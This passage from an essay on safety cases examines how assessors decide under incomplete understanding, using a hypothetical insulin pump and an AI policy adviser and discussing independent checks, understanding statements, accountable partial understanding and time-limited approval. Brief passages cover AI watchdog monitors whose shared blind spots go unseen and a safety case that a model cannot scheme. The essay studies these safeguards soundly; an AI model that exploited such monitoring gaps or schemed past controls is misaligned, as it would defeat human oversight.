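Suppose the variable tracks an early stage of an illness that no doctor has identified, and that this illness plays a part in 80 out of 1,000 dangerous situations. The simulator omits it because the engineers have never heard of it. The detector classifies it as normal because some of the trial patients had a mild form. Both checks miss all 80 situations. Each also misses 20 of the other 920, and if those misses are independent, they overlap in fewer than one case on average. Together, the checks miss about 8% of dangerous situations, which is eight times the company's figure. Each check still misses 10%, so studying either one alone would not reveal the problem.

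The company could look for faults that both checks miss by planting 200 faults in copies of the pump. If each check missed 20 and both missed only two, the misses would appear to be independent. But engineers can plant only faults they can think of, and none of those would involve the unidentified illness. Clymer and colleagues discuss a similar set-up, in which several AI "watchdogs" monitor another system. They suggest training the watchdogs on different data so that they make different mistakes, and say developers could easily verify whether this had worked. That seems too optimistic, because developers can compare only the mistakes they can recognise.

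A more cautious approach is to treat checks as independent only after someone has shown that they are. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes software that builds a safety case automatically from separate test results. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 get a combined score of 0.6, the lower of the two. If the assessor applied that rule to the pump, she would assume that the two checks together catch 90% of dangerous situations instead of 99%. A third check would not raise the figure, so the company would have a reason to find out whether its checks fail independently.

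### Writing down what the assessor understands

An assessor who receives this case has to decide whether she understands it well enough to rely on it. Bloomfield proposed two documents for this purpose. The Understanding Basis gives the reasons why the available understanding is enough for a particular decision. For the pump, it would cover how the argument connects to evidence, which simplifications are true enough, and whether the parts support each other. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker sets out what she herself understands.

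*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out what the signer claims to understand well enough: the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and why she faces this decision rather than another. She should be able to reason about each one, explain it, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it, and say how it might need revising. She can rely on other people for some parts, but must say where she does so and why they deserve her trust.

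The statement also lists what she does not understand and records, for each item, how well she grasps it and whether her decision depends on grasping it. The pump's assessor might not know how the sensor's chemistry works, but that gap can stay because she needs to know only how accurate the sensor is. She also does not know what the variable tracks, and the claim about future users depends on that. Barrett and colleagues would have her resolve such a gap, justify relying on somebody else, or decline to decide.

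The team tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company that wanted an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They began with Google DeepMind's published safety case for the claim that the underlying model could not scheme. They found defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) that they could not answer, so they limited the agent to one department and added controls. They eventually changed the question from whether to use the agent to whether to invest in better controls and evidence.

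Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, starts from the assumption that no person or organisation will fully understand such systems. An organisation's partial understanding is accountable, on his definition, only if it meets six conditions:

- its scope and assumptions are explicit
- people can inspect the evidence independently of the system that produced it
- named people or roles are responsible for each claim and decision
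- the remaining unknowns are on record
- the people who need to act can use the information
- someone keeps it up to date as the system changes

Bloomfield's documents are mostly about whether a particular person understands enough, whereas Dykstra is more concerned with whether an organisation can say who knows what and who is responsible for the rest. One of his examples is a software update for an automated insulin delivery system. He also proposes a test of the last condition, in which auditors make a change, such as replacing a software component, and time how long the organisation takes to notice that some of its evidence no longer applies. For the insulin pump, they might switch to a new sensor supplier.

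#### Confidence without grasp

Someone could complete all this paperwork without understanding the system. A language model could write a fluent Personal Understanding Statement in seconds, and the assessor might sincerely agree with every word. Bloomfield warns that automation can produce coherent documents that nobody has really understood. Zhao's proposal goes further, replacing the human board that would have reviewed the case with an automated gate. Dykstra describes how the person who signs can become a "liability sink", taking the blame for a system she was never in a position to understand or challenge.

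The proposed defence is to test the signer, who might have to defend the case without help from AI or respond to a plausible argument that contains a deliberate mistake. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests but did not take them, so nobody yet knows whether they work. The team found that writing the statements forced members to admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the Understanding Basis themselves. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the method's inventor supported the team and there was no comparison with an ordinary review.

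Even a good test could not cover the part that matters most here, which is what the variable tracks. An examiner could put ten mistakes into a copy of the pump's case and count how many the assessor finds, but he could not deliberately include one about what the variable tracks, because he does not know either. If she found all ten, she would have shown that she understood the rest of the case, but she might also become too confident about the variable. The register is more useful than a high score because it keeps this gap in understanding visible. Dykstra concedes that his register can turn only some unknown dangers into known ones, and that no one yet knows how to measure accountable partial understanding.

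### Trying the same with the policy adviser

System B is the policy adviser that prefers packages mostly because of effect E, a change in how people will live together that nobody has a concept for. Suppose its makers claim that a package of new bus routes, school hours and taxes will not leave the region worse off over thirty years. They could divide this into four subclaims:

1. The package is lawful and affordable.
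2. Its effects on rents, jobs and journey times stay within agreed limits.
3. The system's forecasts are accurate enough.
4. The package's overall effect, including effect E, is acceptable.

Lawyers and accountants can settle whether the package is lawful and affordable. Economists can judge the familiar effects and compare the system's forecasts with the outcomes of earlier policies, though not over thirty years. Together, these checks might establish that the package will probably keep rents within the limit and raise effect E from 0.4 to 0.7.

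The case fails at the next step, from "the package will raise effect E" to "its overall effect is acceptable". The evidence neither supports that step nor gives a reason to reject it, so measuring effect E more precisely would not help. The officials would record in their register that they do not grasp effect E at all and that their decision depends on it.

The officials would also have trouble relying on someone else's judgement, because nobody understands effect E. An AI adviser might tell them that the rise is good. Even if it had an excellent record of predicting rents and jobs, that would be little evidence of how well it judges effect E, because nobody has been able to check its answers on that subject.

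The officials could instead accept only packages that the system expects to leave effect E almost unchanged. This rule has some appeal because people already live with the present level of E, and the officials would need only a way to refer to it. But keeping a quantity constant can do harm. If doctors kept a child's weight constant for ten years, the child would die. Effect E might likewise need to change as the population ages or people move between towns. The rule would also remove the system's main reason for preferring its packages, so the officials would be choosing largely on familiar grounds. A safety case for this restricted use might be possible, but it would cover a much more limited adviser.

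### Deciding on an incomplete case

The pump's case is incomplete but has a good deal of support. Under British safety regulation, as Feakins and colleagues explain, whoever is responsible for a risk must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". They may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. The pump's makers have probably not reached that point, because the cost of a trial that included teenagers and people with fevers would not be grossly disproportionate for a device that could put its users in a coma.

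In the meantime, the assessor could license the pump only for adults whose variable stays in the trial's range, and require them to return to their old treatment when they have a fever. She should check that people can follow this restriction. If half of users have a fever each winter and many do not notice it at first, the restriction makes the case look better without making patients much safer. Barrett and colleagues list a similar warning sign, where a case holds together only because its writers have narrowed the boundary of the system.

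She could also give the approval an expiry date. Clymer and colleagues would have regulators approve a system for a limited period, reassess it before any extension, and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. They also discuss staged deployment, in which use expands gradually. If the pump harms one user in 1,000 a year, each independently of the others, a first year with 1,000 users has about a 63% chance of revealing the problem. But if the same unrecognised illness affects thousands of users in one winter, the earlier stages may not reveal it. The approval should therefore lapse after a fixed time, or sooner if something important changes, such as the software. Dykstra suggests that tolerance of unknowns should expire too, since a gap that is acceptable in an emergency may be unacceptable in permanent use. He would also reduce a system's authority as the evidence for it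 gets weaker.

Reversibility makes an incomplete case easier to accept, but someone has to check what can be reversed. A patient who keeps her old pump can go back to it the same day, though she cannot remove insulin already in her body. The company that runs the grid controller can return control to human operators if they have stayed in practice. *Epistemic Deference to AI* notes that automation can cause a loss of skill, so the operators may need to run the grid regularly to keep this option. The regional government could restore its old bus timetable within a week, but it could not reverse anything that effect E had already changed in people's lives, or even tell whether an attempt had worked.

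When none of these conditions is enough, the assessor has to refuse. Refusal also does harm, because people with diabetes will continue to suffer dangerous lows on their existing treatments, so she should compare the pump with those treatments and not with perfect safety. She should also say what evidence would change her mind. She could ask for a trial in a wider range of patients and an estimate of how often the two checks miss the same dangers. The officials who refuse System B could not name a trial that would settle whether more of effect E is good, because they would not know how to judge the results.
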